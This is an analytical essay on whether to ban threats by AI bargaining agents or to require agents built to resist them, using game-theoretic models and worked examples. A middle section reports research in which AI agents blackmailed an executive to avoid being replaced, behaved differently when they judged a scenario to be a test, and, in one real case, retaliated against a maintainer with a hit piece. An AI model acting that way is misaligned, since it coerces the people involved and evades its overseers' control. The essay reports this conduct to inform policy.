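# Requiring AI agents to resist threats, compared with banning threats

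## What a threat is and when it pays

A threat is a conditional commitment to harm someone unless they meet a demand. Kidnappers, racketeers and governments make threats, and AI agents that bargain for people, companies or states could come to make them too. Suppose there are many powerful agents of this kind, each advancing the interests of a person or body called its principal. Suppose also that an authority, the enforcer, may intervene for a few stated purposes and otherwise leaves the agents alone. If one of those purposes is stopping coercion, the enforcer can use a conduct ban or a design mandate. A conduct ban forbids agents to make threats or carry them out, and punishes those that do. A design mandate requires developers to build agents that resist threats in a stated way, so that threatening one of them gains nothing or does no harm.

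The choice matters more for AI agents than for people because AI agents may be better at credible commitment, which means binding one's own future behaviour in a way that others can check and believe. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, thought it "a remarkable institutional fact" that neither persons nor nations have any simple, universal way to bind themselves. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a research organisation's list of open problems, suggests that anyone who has solved the problem of aligning an AI system could program it to follow through on certain commitments, then hand control to it. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan of work for the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of subagents that must follow instructions which outsiders can audit. Such tools let honest bargainers promise to cooperate if the other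 side has promised the same. They also make threats easier to believe, and they can start commitment races, in which each side hurries to bind itself first.

Language models have already shown some coercive behaviour. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites work by Campedelli and colleagues in which giving agents roles, without instructions on how to act, could lead to coercion or manipulation. But such coercion need not involve a commitment that others can verify, and the claims below about agents that can make such commitments rest on theory.

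### Where the comparison comes from

A ban is the obvious remedy for threats, and most legal systems already have one, but Forethought's *Better Futures* gives reasons to doubt that a ban is enough. The essays describe a hopeful future in which groups with different values trade under iron-clad contracts, and they present threats as the thing most likely to spoil it. For example, someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat a great many of them purely to extract resources from someone who cares. Existing law punishes threats of violence and some kinds of blackmail, but it has never excluded every value-destroying threat of this kind, which suggests that an objective line may be very hard to draw. The essays also question whether all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, and whether that system would last.

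Rules that bind the target of a threat have a long history. Schelling's examples of devices that protect people from threats include the time lock on a bank vault and the mandatory secret ballot. Coercing a voter achieves little if she cannot prove how she voted. Secrecy has to be mandatory because a coercer could otherwise begin by demanding that she waive it. Schelling also offers, as a "perhaps impractical suggestion", a law that would confine a kidnap victim's friends and relatives as soon as the kidnapping occurred. With nobody free to pay, the prospect of ransom would be too poor to justify the crime.

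Almost no published work discusses a legal requirement to design AI agents to resist threats. DiGiovanni presents threat-resistant designs as options that AI companies should keep open where doing so is easy, and Forethought lists them among research projects. The closest published proposal is *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025), which argues that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be designed to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. This design rule would keep agents from committing extortion where extortion is a crime, but it would not make them harder to extort. Anyone comparing a ban on threats with a design mandate therefore has to reason from work written for other purposes.

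### What makes something a threat

A threat is a commitment by one agent, the threatener, to harm another, the target, unless the target meets a demand. This section adds a condition to the opening definition, which is that carrying out the harm would leave the threatener worse off or, at best, no better off.

A threat differs from a warning in that carrying it out would leave the person who made it worse off. In Schelling's account, a shopkeeper who says he will cut his price if his rival does is giving a warning, because he would want to match the cut even if he had said nothing. A driver who says she will ram any car that fails to give way is making a threat. She doesn't want to ram anyone, even after another driver refuses to yield, and she gains only if the other driver believes her and gives way.

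The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* measures harm against a default, roughly what the threatener would have done if it were just pursuing its own goals. The essay concedes that this baseline is vague, and the line between threats and offers depends on it. On payoffs alone, extortion looks just like trade, since in both cases two parties negotiate terms for avoiding an outcome that is worse for each of them. But giving in to an extortionist attracts more extortionists, whereas striking a good bargain attracts more people who want to trade.

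### Why anyone believes a threat

In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture from 1959, Ellsberg (1968) describes threats as inherently implausible, because carrying one out after the target has refused usually harms the threatener or is irrational. In his model, the victim chooses whether to resist or comply, and the threatener chooses whether to accept the result or punish. He names four ways the threatener can get around this problem. It can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it loses by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear (or be) irrational.

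Schelling's remedies overlap with these but are more institutional. A threatener may stake its reputation on following through, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the matter over to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat and who bears none of the resulting losses. An AI subagent with fixed instructions fits this last role better than a human agent, who can have second thoughts.

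*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models a threat as a two-stage game. First the target decides whether to concede. If it concedes, it hands over an amount R and the game ends. If it refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out the threat. If the threatener does, the target loses T and the threatener loses C. If the threatener backs down, neither side gains or loses anything. T is larger than R, so the target would rather concede than suffer the harm.

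Game theorists solve such a game by working backward from the last move. Once the target has refused, the threatener would lose C by carrying out the threat and nothing by backing down, so it backs down. The target can foresee this, so it refuses, and the threat achieves nothing. This pair of plans is called the only subgame-perfect equilibrium because every other pair relies on a player to do something it would have no reason to do when the time came.

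Baumann then makes one change. Let the threatener's payoff from carrying out the threat be a quantity θ that only the threatener knows. Usually θ is negative, but sometimes, perhaps because the threatener has a reputation to keep up, it is zero or more, and then the threatener goes ahead. The target knows only the odds. It concedes if

R < P(θ ≥ 0) · T,

that is, if the demand is smaller than the harm multiplied by the chance that the threat is real. With a demand of 10 and a harm of 100, any chance above one in ten is enough to make the target pay. And if the chance is lower than that, the target refuses and every so often meets a threatener who means it. So threats can end in real destruction even when both sides reason correctly throughout.

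A large T relative to C makes extortion easier, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists it as a condition under which extortion works well, but it is not strictly necessary. Schelling points out that a threat to smash an old car with a new one may succeed if the other driver believes it. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, sets out to disprove the common claim that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more than it hurts whoever carries it out.

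### A worked example

In a simple case from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice can press a button that would destroy Bob's $10,000 at a cost to her of $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. In a version with rounder numbers, used here to compare the two rules, Alice demands R = 10 from Bob's agent. Carrying out the threat would cost her C = 2 and Bob T = 100. She has bound herself in advance to carry out the threat whenever the agent refuses.

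Three more quantities are needed, none of them in Baumann's paper. Let q be the probability that Bob's agent concedes, s the chance that an enforcer punishes Alice for making the threat, and F the size of the penalty. Her expected gain from threatening is then

qR − (1 − q)C − sF.

Alice collects R when the agent concedes, pays C when it refuses, and risks the penalty either way. Suppose q = 0.6 and there is no enforcer. Alice expects to gain 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2, so the threat is profitable. Bob expects to lose 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46. Of that 46, only 6 goes to Alice. The other 40 is destruction that occurs only when his agent refuses.

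The value of 0.6 for q is best read as the share of agents like Bob's that give in. Alice is certain to follow through, so by Baumann's rule a target that considered only this encounter would always pay 10 to avoid losing 100. But few targets can consider only one encounter, because other threateners learn from a concession that the agent pays. An agent that expects to face and pay more than nine further demands of the same size would do better to lose 100 now if that deterred the other threateners. Only some agents are in that position, and Alice cannot tell which.

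### Two aims behind one phrase

Each device for stopping coercion changes a different term. A conduct ban raises sF. A refusal design lowers q by making the agent concede so rarely that threatening it loses the threatener money. A deflection design lowers T by making threats, if carried out, hit something harmless. The usual proposal for deflection is a surrogate goal, an added goal that is worthless to Bob but that his agent defends as firmly as the things Bob values, so that Alice threatens that goal instead. The table compares all three using illustrative numbers, assuming that the ban has a one-in-ten chance of punishment and a penalty of 60, the refusal design concedes one time in ten, and the deflection design works perfectly.

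| | What changes | Alice's expected gain from threatening | Bob's expected loss if she threatens anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | nothing | 5.2 | 46 |
| Conduct ban | sF rises from 0 to 6 | −0.8 | 46 |
| Refusal design | q falls from 0.6 to 0.1 | −0.8 | 91 |
| Deflection design | T falls from 100 to 0 | 5.2 | 6 |

With these numbers, the ban and the refusal design give Alice the same reason to leave Bob alone. If she threatens him anyway, through miscalculation or spite, Bob is no worse off under the ban than before. Under the refusal design, he expects to lose 91, because his agent refuses nearly every demand and Alice carries out nearly every threat.

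Retaliation raises C, the cost of carrying out a threat, but neither rule depends on it. In the button story, Bob might have a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, her cost of carrying out the threat rises from $500 to $2,500, and his total loss rises from $10,000 to $11,000. The essay suggests that retaliation in a broad sense, including legal prosecution, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare. But a counterthreat like Bob's affects the threatener only if the target refuses. If C is five times as high in the running example and q stays at 0.6, Alice still comes out 2 ahead. A legal penalty, however, can apply to her even when Bob's agent has paid.

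Alice's formula does not include T. The harm to Bob matters to her only because it moves his agent to concede, and deflection relies on this. The agent must still concede to surrogate threats six times in ten, as though 100 were still at stake. If it ignored harm to the surrogate, it would refuse every surrogate threat, and Alice would go back to threatening what Bob really cares about.

"Built so that threats do not pay" is therefore a loose description of what a design mandate could require, since it fits refusal designs but not surrogate goals, which deliberately leave Alice's 5.2 unchanged. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann classifies changes to an agent's goals as threatener-hostile, threatener-neutral or threatener-friendly, depending on whether they make threats against the agent less attractive, equally attractive or more attractive. A surrogate goal should be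 as close to neutral as possible, because a friendlier one would help threateners gain resources and a hostile one might give them a reason to punish the agent for adopting it, by attacking its original goals. Baumann does not consider the risk of punishment decisive, and allows that a firm commitment never to give in may turn out to be valuable. But he says explicitly that surrogate goals do not prevent the loss of resources to extortion, or stop a malicious agent from using the proceeds to become more powerful.

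How much that omission matters depends on which loss the enforcer most wants to prevent. Forethought considers a case where executed threats take up 1% of all resources. Even worst-case threats lower the value of the future by only two percentage points if bad outcomes weigh the same as good ones, but they make the future as a whole worse than nothing if bad outcomes weigh a hundred times as much. Under the second weighting, shrinking T matters a great deal even if extortion goes on as before. But the same essay points out that people who are unwilling to make threats could lose most of what they own to extortion without anyone executing a threat. This happens in the example when q is 1. Alice takes 10 from Bob each time she asks, nothing is destroyed, and a surrogate goal does not reduce Bob's losses.

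## Banning threats: definition, detection and penalty

To ban threats, an enforcer has to define the forbidden act, learn when an agent commits it, find out who is responsible, and impose a penalty that outweighs the gain. If the enforcer fails at any of these steps, an agent still gains by making threats. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about how to define a threat, even though clear cases such as a mugging are easy to recognise.

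### The baseline problem

Much of that argument starts from the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry gives a simplified version of his account. P coerces Q if P wants to keep Q from doing something, P credibly tells Q that a consequence will follow that makes doing it worse for Q than not doing it, and Q holds back partly to avoid that consequence. On this account, a threatener whom Q defies has only attempted coercion. A ban has to cover attempts too, because in the running example the destruction happens only when Bob's agent refuses.

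The harder problem is telling threats from offers, because in both, P will do one thing if and only if Q does another. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. Philosophers distinguish the two by a baseline, which is how Q would have fared without the proposal. The proposal is a threat if the outcome Q likes less is worse than the baseline, and otherwise an offer. The robber is making a threat because someone who keeps her wallet normally comes to no harm. A travel agent is making an offer, since someone who doesn't pay for a holiday normally doesn't get one.

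Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his best-known example, a slave owner who regularly beats his slave proposes to skip a beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because the slave should not be beaten at all. When the two baselines conflicted, Nozick used whichever the recipient would prefer. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to settle every case. On that view, an employer who proposes to fire workers for shirking is coercing them, because they would prefer to be idle on full pay.

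Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), the standard work, defines threats against a moral baseline. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which usually means that the proposer would violate her rights. It coerces her only if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in. A ban should probably use only the first condition. The second depends on the target's situation, so someone who made a threat would escape the penalty if the target happened to have a reasonable alternative to giving in.

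A ban that used what usually happens as its baseline would also be easy to evade. An agent could harm its target until the harm became routine, then offer to stop in exchange for something. David Zimmerman describes a less obvious version, in which an employer offers starvation wages to a destitute man on an island after making sure that nobody there can build a boat. Zimmerman's baseline is how the man would have fared without the employer's interference.

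### A boycott, a price rise and protection money

Suppose some customers tell a shop that they will buy elsewhere unless it stops selling fur. The shop expected their business, so if they leave, it ends up worse off than it had predicted. The customers also lose a shop they liked. A boycott therefore fits the earlier definition of a threat, a conditional commitment to do something that harms both the target and oneself. But the shop has no right to anyone's business, and the law allows such demands. *An Economic Analysis of Threats and Their Illegality* (Shavell, 1993) gives the example of a buyer who threatens to withdraw business unless the price comes down, which is common and legal.

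Suppose a supplier raises its price from 10 to 12. *Coercion* (2026), a university ethics handout, explains that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used this kind of case against Nozick. The customers are worse off than before, yet the supplier has only made them a poorer offer. Judged against a moral baseline, the new price is also just an offer, unless the supplier has already contracted to deliver at 10. Demanding 12 would then be a threat to break the contract. The cost to the proposer doesn't settle whether a proposal is a threat, because a supplier making an ordinary offer also loses money by refusing to sell if it could still profit at 10.

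Protection money is harder to classify because the same words can describe a service or a crime. A man might ask a shopkeeper for a weekly payment and promise that the shop will not burn. The enforcer has to know whether he would guard the shop against arsonists, which is a security service, or set the fire himself if he weren't paid, which is extortion.

| Proposal | Judged by what the target expected | Judged by what the target is entitled to | Would carrying it out cost the proposer? |
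|---|---|---|---|
| Boycott | Threat | Not a threat | Yes, a shop they liked |
| Price rise, no contract | Threat | Not a threat | Yes, if the old price was still profitable |
| Protection money, on a street where the racketeer has burned non-payers for years | Offer | Threat | Yes, effort and risk |

A baseline of entitlement matches ordinary judgment in all three cases, but only if the enforcer can specify what everyone is entitled to, and groups with different values disagree about that. For example, where mistreating animals is legal, the target in Forethought's animal case has no legal right to prevent it, so there is no threat under a baseline of legal rights.

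Blackmail raises the same difficulty. *Competing Theories of Blackmail* describes an acquaintance who is having an affair. It is legal to tell his wife, but it is a crime to demand $100 for keeping quiet. A ban confined to threats of unlawful acts would not cover this demand, or much of what worries Forethought.

Another approach is to ask whether the proposer would have done the same thing without making a demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describe a case in which Jones disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith offers to change his habits for a fee. Gorr's theory counts this as coercive. That seems wrong if Smith enjoys television, but right if he watches it only so that Jones will pay him to stop. The same question separates a farmer who wants compensation for giving up factory farming from someone who breeds animals purely to threaten them.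 But this test again wrongly counts a boycott as a threat, since the customers would have stayed if they had made no demand. It also requires evidence about what an agent would have done without the demand.

A workable ban might forbid every threat of unlawful harm and list the lawful acts that agents may not threaten purely for leverage. This rule would be fairly clear, but agents could look for harms that the list leaves out.

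The ban would also need an exemption for the enforcer, because its penalties are themselves conditional commitments to do harm. *Factors of extortion scenarios* classes criminal prosecution as a "legitimate" threat. The usual defence is Kant's argument that coercion is justified when it prevents other violations of rights, because it then hinders a hindrance to freedom. The ban would have to specify separately whether private retaliation, such as Bob's counter-button, is allowed.

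### Threats that AI agents have made

The best-known evidence that AI agents issue threats comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 report on experiments by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In the main experiment, each of 16 models played an email agent at a fictional company, with instructions to promote American interests. The company's emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the agent with a model that had different goals, and that he was having an affair. Anthropic wrote the emails so that honest persuasion looked hopeless and nobody senior to the executive was reachable. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so 80% of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick never did.

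Blackmail rates depended heavily on the agent's motive. When the replacement model had the same goals, and the agent had no assigned goal to defend, Claude Opus 4 still used blackmail in 86% of runs, while GPT-4.1's rate fell to about zero. With no replacement and no conflict of goals, none of the models used blackmail. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its rate from 96% to 37%, so a prohibition in an agent's instructions reduced blackmail but fell far short of preventing it.

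These were threats in the full sense, because exposing the affair after the shutdown would have gained the agent nothing. An enforcer who saw only the messages might have struggled to prove that some of them were blackmail. In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 told Kyle that he had personal considerations deserving careful thought, that it had information which could affect "corporate and personal outcomes", and that the next seven minutes would matter. It hinted at the affair without making an explicit threat, and wrote in its reasoning that this preserved plausible deniability.

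Newer Claude models do much better on these tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude Opus 4.5 has a misconduct rate of 0%. They also trained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured its average rate of misconduct across scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well and led to better results on a broader audit.

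A good score on a blackmail test can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero after training on scenarios like the test, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. They say Opus 4.5's 0% rate applies to their current tests and is not a guarantee.

Other developers' models vary widely in how often they misbehave. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested ten models in 35 workplace scenarios, 25 times each. In each scenario the agent discovered a pressure on itself, such as a planned shutdown, and an opportunity to misbehave. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62.1% of runs, Grok 4.20 in 36.3%, GPT-5.5 in 4.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0.2%. When both the pressure and the opportunity were absent, no model misbehaved in more than 1.3% of runs. These figures cover seven kinds of misconduct, including deception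 and gaming of evaluations. Only one of the seven includes coercion, so the rate of actual threats is lower by an unknown amount.

It is also unclear how well these rates predict behaviour outside a test. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in an evaluation, the model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it judged the situation real and 6.5% of those where it judged it a test. *From 8B to Frontier*, a rerun of the experiments on small and leading models, says that the latest Claude and GPT models seem extremely good at spotting evaluations. Some of the recent improvement could therefore come from models recognising the test. On the other hand, researchers who look for misconduct build scenarios to provoke it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, advise caution about their own rates for this reason, and add that a low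 rate may only mean that they had not found the setup to which a particular model is vulnerable.

In all these experiments, the agents turn to misconduct on their own initiative. A ban also has to deal with principals who want their agents to extort. In those cases, better training by the developer helps only if the agent refuses even when its principal tells it to extort.

### Learning of a threat and tracing it

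A February 2026 case shows how hard attribution can be even when the conduct is public. An AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, calls this an attempt to shame him into accepting the changes, and Lynch and colleagues likewise call it coercion. Strictly speaking, it wasn't a threat, because the agent did the harm first and attached no explicit condition. A ban on conditional demands might not cover it, although other maintainers could learn from the attack that an agent may retaliate if they refuse it.

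Finding out who was responsible took volunteers and some luck. Shambaugh analysed the agent's activity logs in a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, and found that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. That suggested it was acting autonomously, but didn't show whether a person had ordered the attack. The operator later came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's follow-up, preserved by Longterm Wiki, the operator called the agent a social experiment and had rotated it among models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it was doing. An enforcer that relied on providers' reports would have received only fragments, and would also have had to decide whether to punish the operator for an attack they may not have ordered.

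Private threats are harder to detect. A target that pays has reason not to report the threat, since reporting it may bring on the harm it paid to avoid. A breach of the ban does at least leave a message or a payment for investigators to find, whereas someone inspecting an agent's design must judge behaviour that hasn't happened yet.

### How large the penalty has to be

Without a ban, Alice expects to gain 5.2 by threatening Bob. A ban deters her only if the expected penalty, the chance of punishment s times its size F, is greater than that:

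sF > 5.2, or F > 5.2 / s.

If the enforcer punishes half of all threats, any penalty above 10.4 is enough to deter Alice. If it punishes one in ten, the penalty must be above 52, more than five times what she demanded, and if it punishes one in a hundred, the penalty must be above 520. Making her return the 10 and pay another 10 would cost her at most 20. With a one-in-ten chance of punishment, her expected loss would be at most 2, so she would still threaten.

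The necessary penalty also rises with the share of targets who pay, so a ban is weakest where targets give in most readily. If every target paid, Alice would gain 10 from each threat, and with s still at one in ten the penalty would have to exceed 100. In practice s would probably fall as well. Suppose the enforcer punishes 2% of the threats that end in quiet payment and 22% of those that end in visible destruction. When six targets in ten pay, the overall chance of punishment is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.22, or 10%, and a penalty just above 52 is enough. When all of them pay, the chance is 2% and the penalty must exceed 500.

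Alice may not have that much to lose. If she owns only 30, a one-in-ten chance of losing everything costs her 3 on average, so she still gains 2.2 on average by making the threat. The enforcer would have to punish more than 17% of threats, find some penalty other than a fine, or make someone else liable. AI agents make this problem worse, since an agent may own nothing and its operator may be able to replace it cheaply after a shutdown. One answer would be to require operators to deposit more than 52 before their agents may bargain. This reverses Ellsberg's forfeit, since the threatener would lose the money for making a threat rather than for backing down from one.

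Some threateners are beyond the enforcer's reach. If an agent runs in a country that ignores the ban, s is zero, and no penalty is large enough to deter it. The enforcer might still cut the agent off from trade or payments, but that matters only to a threatener that needs them.

The formula also assumes that threateners weigh penalties by their probability, which may not be true of AI agents. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 actions at the nuclear level, which ranged from signalling to actual use. More often they escalated in turn, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Framing could also greatly change a model's behaviour. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every open-ended game against the other models, but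 when the scenario set a deadline, it became willing to launch nuclear strikes and won 75% of its games.

The result of Payne's war games is weak evidence about how agents would respond to law, because a rival differs from a court, and models told to lead a state in a crisis had reasons to fight on that an agent facing a fine would lack. Still, an enforcer should test whether agents respond to a penalty before relying on the arithmetic. The few threats that deterred in the games came from players that had already shown they would follow through, which suggests that a record of punishing offenders would deter more than a high penalty set in law.

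### Whom a ban protects

Alice faces the expected penalty whomever she threatens, whether Bob uses the latest agent, an old one that nobody maintains, or no agent at all. A ban therefore also protects human targets, such as the fictional Kyle and the real Shambaugh, whom developers cannot redesign to resist threats. The targets don't have to do anything to be protected, and a single successful prosecution may deter threats against many others.

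A ban also puts the blame on the aggressor. Bob commits no offence whether he pays or refuses. Schelling's imagined law against ransom would discourage kidnappers as a penalty does, but by locking up the victim's family. Shavell finds a wider benefit in punishing blackmail, which is that people can speak and act freely without fear of having to pay to keep something lawful but embarrassing secret. People gain this even if nobody ever threatens them, provided they trust the enforcer to act.

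## Agents built to refuse threats

The enforcer cannot punish a threatener in a country that ignores the ban, but the threatener still loses money if its targets refuse to pay. Refusal designs rely on that loss. They can protect Bob without a court or a deposit, as long as Alice knows how his agent will respond and cares about the loss.

### Never conceding

The simplest refusal design is an agent that never concedes. In the running example, Alice demands 10, and if she carried out her threat, she would lose 2 and Bob would lose 100. If she knows that Bob's agent will never concede (q = 0), she can only lose 2 by threatening him. As long as she responds to incentives, she leaves him alone, and Bob never suffers the loss of 100 that his agent was prepared to accept.

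The agent has to commit to refusing before it is threatened. By Baumann's rule, an agent that decides case by case will give up 10 to avoid losing 100. Alice can predict this, so a promise to refuse won't deter her if the agent can reconsider it.

She also has to know about the commitment. If she can't tell Bob's agent from any other, she will assume that it concedes six times in ten, like the rest, and threaten it just as readily. Bob then suffers the consequences of refusing without having deterred the threat. A developer who keeps an agent's refusal policy secret, perhaps to stop rivals studying it, therefore prevents the policy from deterring threats.

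*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that many people have a strong intuition against giving in to extortion. An agent can be programmed to keep refusing even under pressure that could override a person's intuition.

### The break-even concession rate

Deterrence doesn't require an agent to refuse every time. Without an enforcer, Alice's expected gain from a threat is qR − (1 − q)C, which comes to zero when

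q = C / (R + C).

This is the break-even concession rate. In the running example it is 2/12, or one in six. If Bob's agent concedes less often than that, Alice loses money on average by threatening it.

The break-even rate depends only on the ratio of what Alice stands to gain to what she stands to lose. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, an essay on what makes extortion attractive, uses this ratio, R/C, as one of its three measures. For the $1,000 demand and the $500 button, the ratio is 2 and the break-even rate is one in three. If the button cost her $5,000, the ratio would be 0.2, and Bob's agent could concede up to five times in six without making the threat profitable. According to the essay, extortion should work well only if the ratio is above 1, which means a break-even rate below one half.

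The essay's other two measures concern the target. One is the demand divided by the extra loss from refusing, R/(T − R), and the other is T/C. The essay expects extortion to work well only if R/(T − R) is below 1 and T/C is above 1. In the running example, the three measures are 5, 0.11 and 50, all of which favour Alice.

An agent can't use the same concession rate for every demand, because Alice chooses how much to demand. Suppose Bob's agent conceded one time in six whatever the amount. Alice would do better to demand 50, which would bring her 50/6 − 5/6 × 2, or about 6.7 per threat. Against a demand of 50, the break-even rate is 2/52, or just under 4%. The agent has to concede less often as the demand rises, and Alice has to know that it will.

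The less Alice loses by carrying out a threat, the less often the agent can concede and still deter her. If she would lose only 0.1, the break-even rate for a demand of 10 would be about 1%. A software agent may lose almost nothing by doing many of the harms it could threaten, such as publishing a stolen file. To deter threats like these, the threatened agent has to refuse almost always.

A developer can also reduce R, the amount that Alice stands to gain. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* suggests holding resources that an extortionist can't use. If Bob had a PhD instead of money, Alice couldn't extort him even with a button that would annul it and erase what he had learned, because he would have nothing that she wanted. The essay concedes that this may not be very practical. An agent that trades for its principal needs assets that it can hand over, and an extortionist can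 demand them too.

### Conceding some of the time

The idea of mixing refusal with concession comes partly from work on fairness. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) imagines two programs that can read each other's code and will play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Over the four rounds, each program therefore gets 12 points if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

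Suppose the second program will cooperate in three rounds and defect in the fourth, on condition that the first cooperates in all four. The first would get 9 and the second 14. Nine is better than 8, but Yudkowsky thinks the first program should refuse, because otherwise every program that could read its code would offer it this deal and nothing better.

Refusing everything short of an even split is wasteful, though, if the other side honestly has a different idea of what is fair. Suppose the second program thinks the fair outcome is 11 for the first and 13 for itself. Yudkowsky would have the first program reject that but accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other. Both do better than the 8 they would get from fighting. The second program gets less than the 12 it would have had from an even split, so it gains nothing by asking for more. The informal principle is to accept an unfair bargain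 only if the other side also does worse than it would have under a fair one. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes this in a model where each player has a set of outcomes in which it does not regard itself as exploited.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested a less wasteful rule, under which each side receives what the other considers its fair share. In this example, the first program would get 11 and the second 12. Other readers pointed out that a player's own payoff would then no longer depend on how little it awarded the other, so it could cut the other's share out of spite, or threaten to, without losing anything itself. Yudkowsky's version avoids this by reducing the payoff of any side that makes an unfair demand.

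Yudkowsky later restated the principle in terms of probabilities in a work of fiction. In the Ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of 10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. A responder who accepts 5 or more and rejects anything less gives the proposer a reason to be fair, but gets nothing from a proposer who offers 4. The probabilistic responder accepts an offer of 4 with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer, who would keep 6, then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, so offering 5 would have been better. The responder expects about 3.3 from the unfair offer instead of nothing. The responder accepts even an offer of 1 with a probability just under 5/9.

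The savings can be much larger in Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other. If neither swerves, each loses 100. If one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5, and if both swerve, nothing happens. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would be fair, and is worth 2 to each driver on average. Suppose one driver commits to going straight instead. If the other yields 97% of the time, the committed driver expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the 2 from the coin toss. The driver who usually yields expects to lose about 4, while a driver who never yielded would lose 100.

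Under the same rule, an agent can therefore yield 97% of the time in Chicken but less than 17% of the time to Alice, because the aggressors lose different amounts when refused. The committed driver loses 100 in a crash, so a 3% risk is enough to deter it. Alice loses only 2 by carrying out her threat, so Bob's agent has to refuse her more than five times in six. Probabilistic refusal is much better than flat refusal when conflict is about as bad for the threatener as for the target, but it helps Bob much less against threats that would hurt him far more than the threatener, which are the ones that make extortion attractive.

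### When deterrence fails

Bob's losses if Alice threatens him anyway are large under any concession rate that would have deterred her.

| How often Bob's agent concedes | Alice's expected gain from threatening | Bob's expected loss if she threatens anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −2 | 100 |
| One time in six | 0 | 85 |
| Always | 10 | 10 |

Whether refusing is better for Bob depends on what share of potential threateners it fails to deter. Suppose that all of them would threaten an agent that always concedes, and that only a stubborn minority would threaten one that always refuses. Bob then loses less by always refusing if fewer than 10% are stubborn, since he loses ten times as much when he refuses a threat as when he concedes. Conceding just under one time in six raises this limit only slightly, to about 12%. Both limits depend on the size of the harm, T. If T were 1,000 instead of 100,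 always refusing would be better for Bob only if fewer than 1% of potential threateners were stubborn.

Some threateners have good reasons to be stubborn. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that mafia members and school bullies may gain respect or status by carrying out threats. For such a threatener, C can be zero, and then it loses nothing even if the target flatly refuses. According to the essay, the effects on reputation are probably bad for the threatener in most cases, but this is far from clear. Others may be stubborn because they miscalculated or committed themselves before they knew whom they would face.

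Bob's agent should get out of the way of a rolling boulder, because a boulder doesn't respond to incentives. But if the agent also gives way to any threatener that seems equally unresponsive, Alice has a reason to make herself seem unresponsive, or to send a representative who has no authority to back down. Defenders of refusal answer that the agent should consider how the threatener became so rigid. It should give way if the rigidity has nothing to do with extracting concessions, and refuse if somebody created it for that purpose. This removes Alice's incentive in theory, but the agent would need to know the history of the threatener's design, which an extortionist has a strong reason to hide.

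The agent may not know what a threat would cost the threatener either. If C could be anywhere from 1 to 4, the break-even rate for a demand of 10 could be anywhere from 9% to 29%, and a cautious agent would concede less than 9% of the time. An agent that knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs should refuse outright. Otherwise Alice can profit by exaggerating her costs. Suppose she persuades Bob's agent that carrying out the threat would cost her 20. The agent then calculates a break-even rate of two in three and concedes almost that often, which brings her about 6 per threat, because her true cost is still 2. Threateners usually understate the cost of carrying out a threat to make it believable, but this kind of agent would give them a reason to overstate it.

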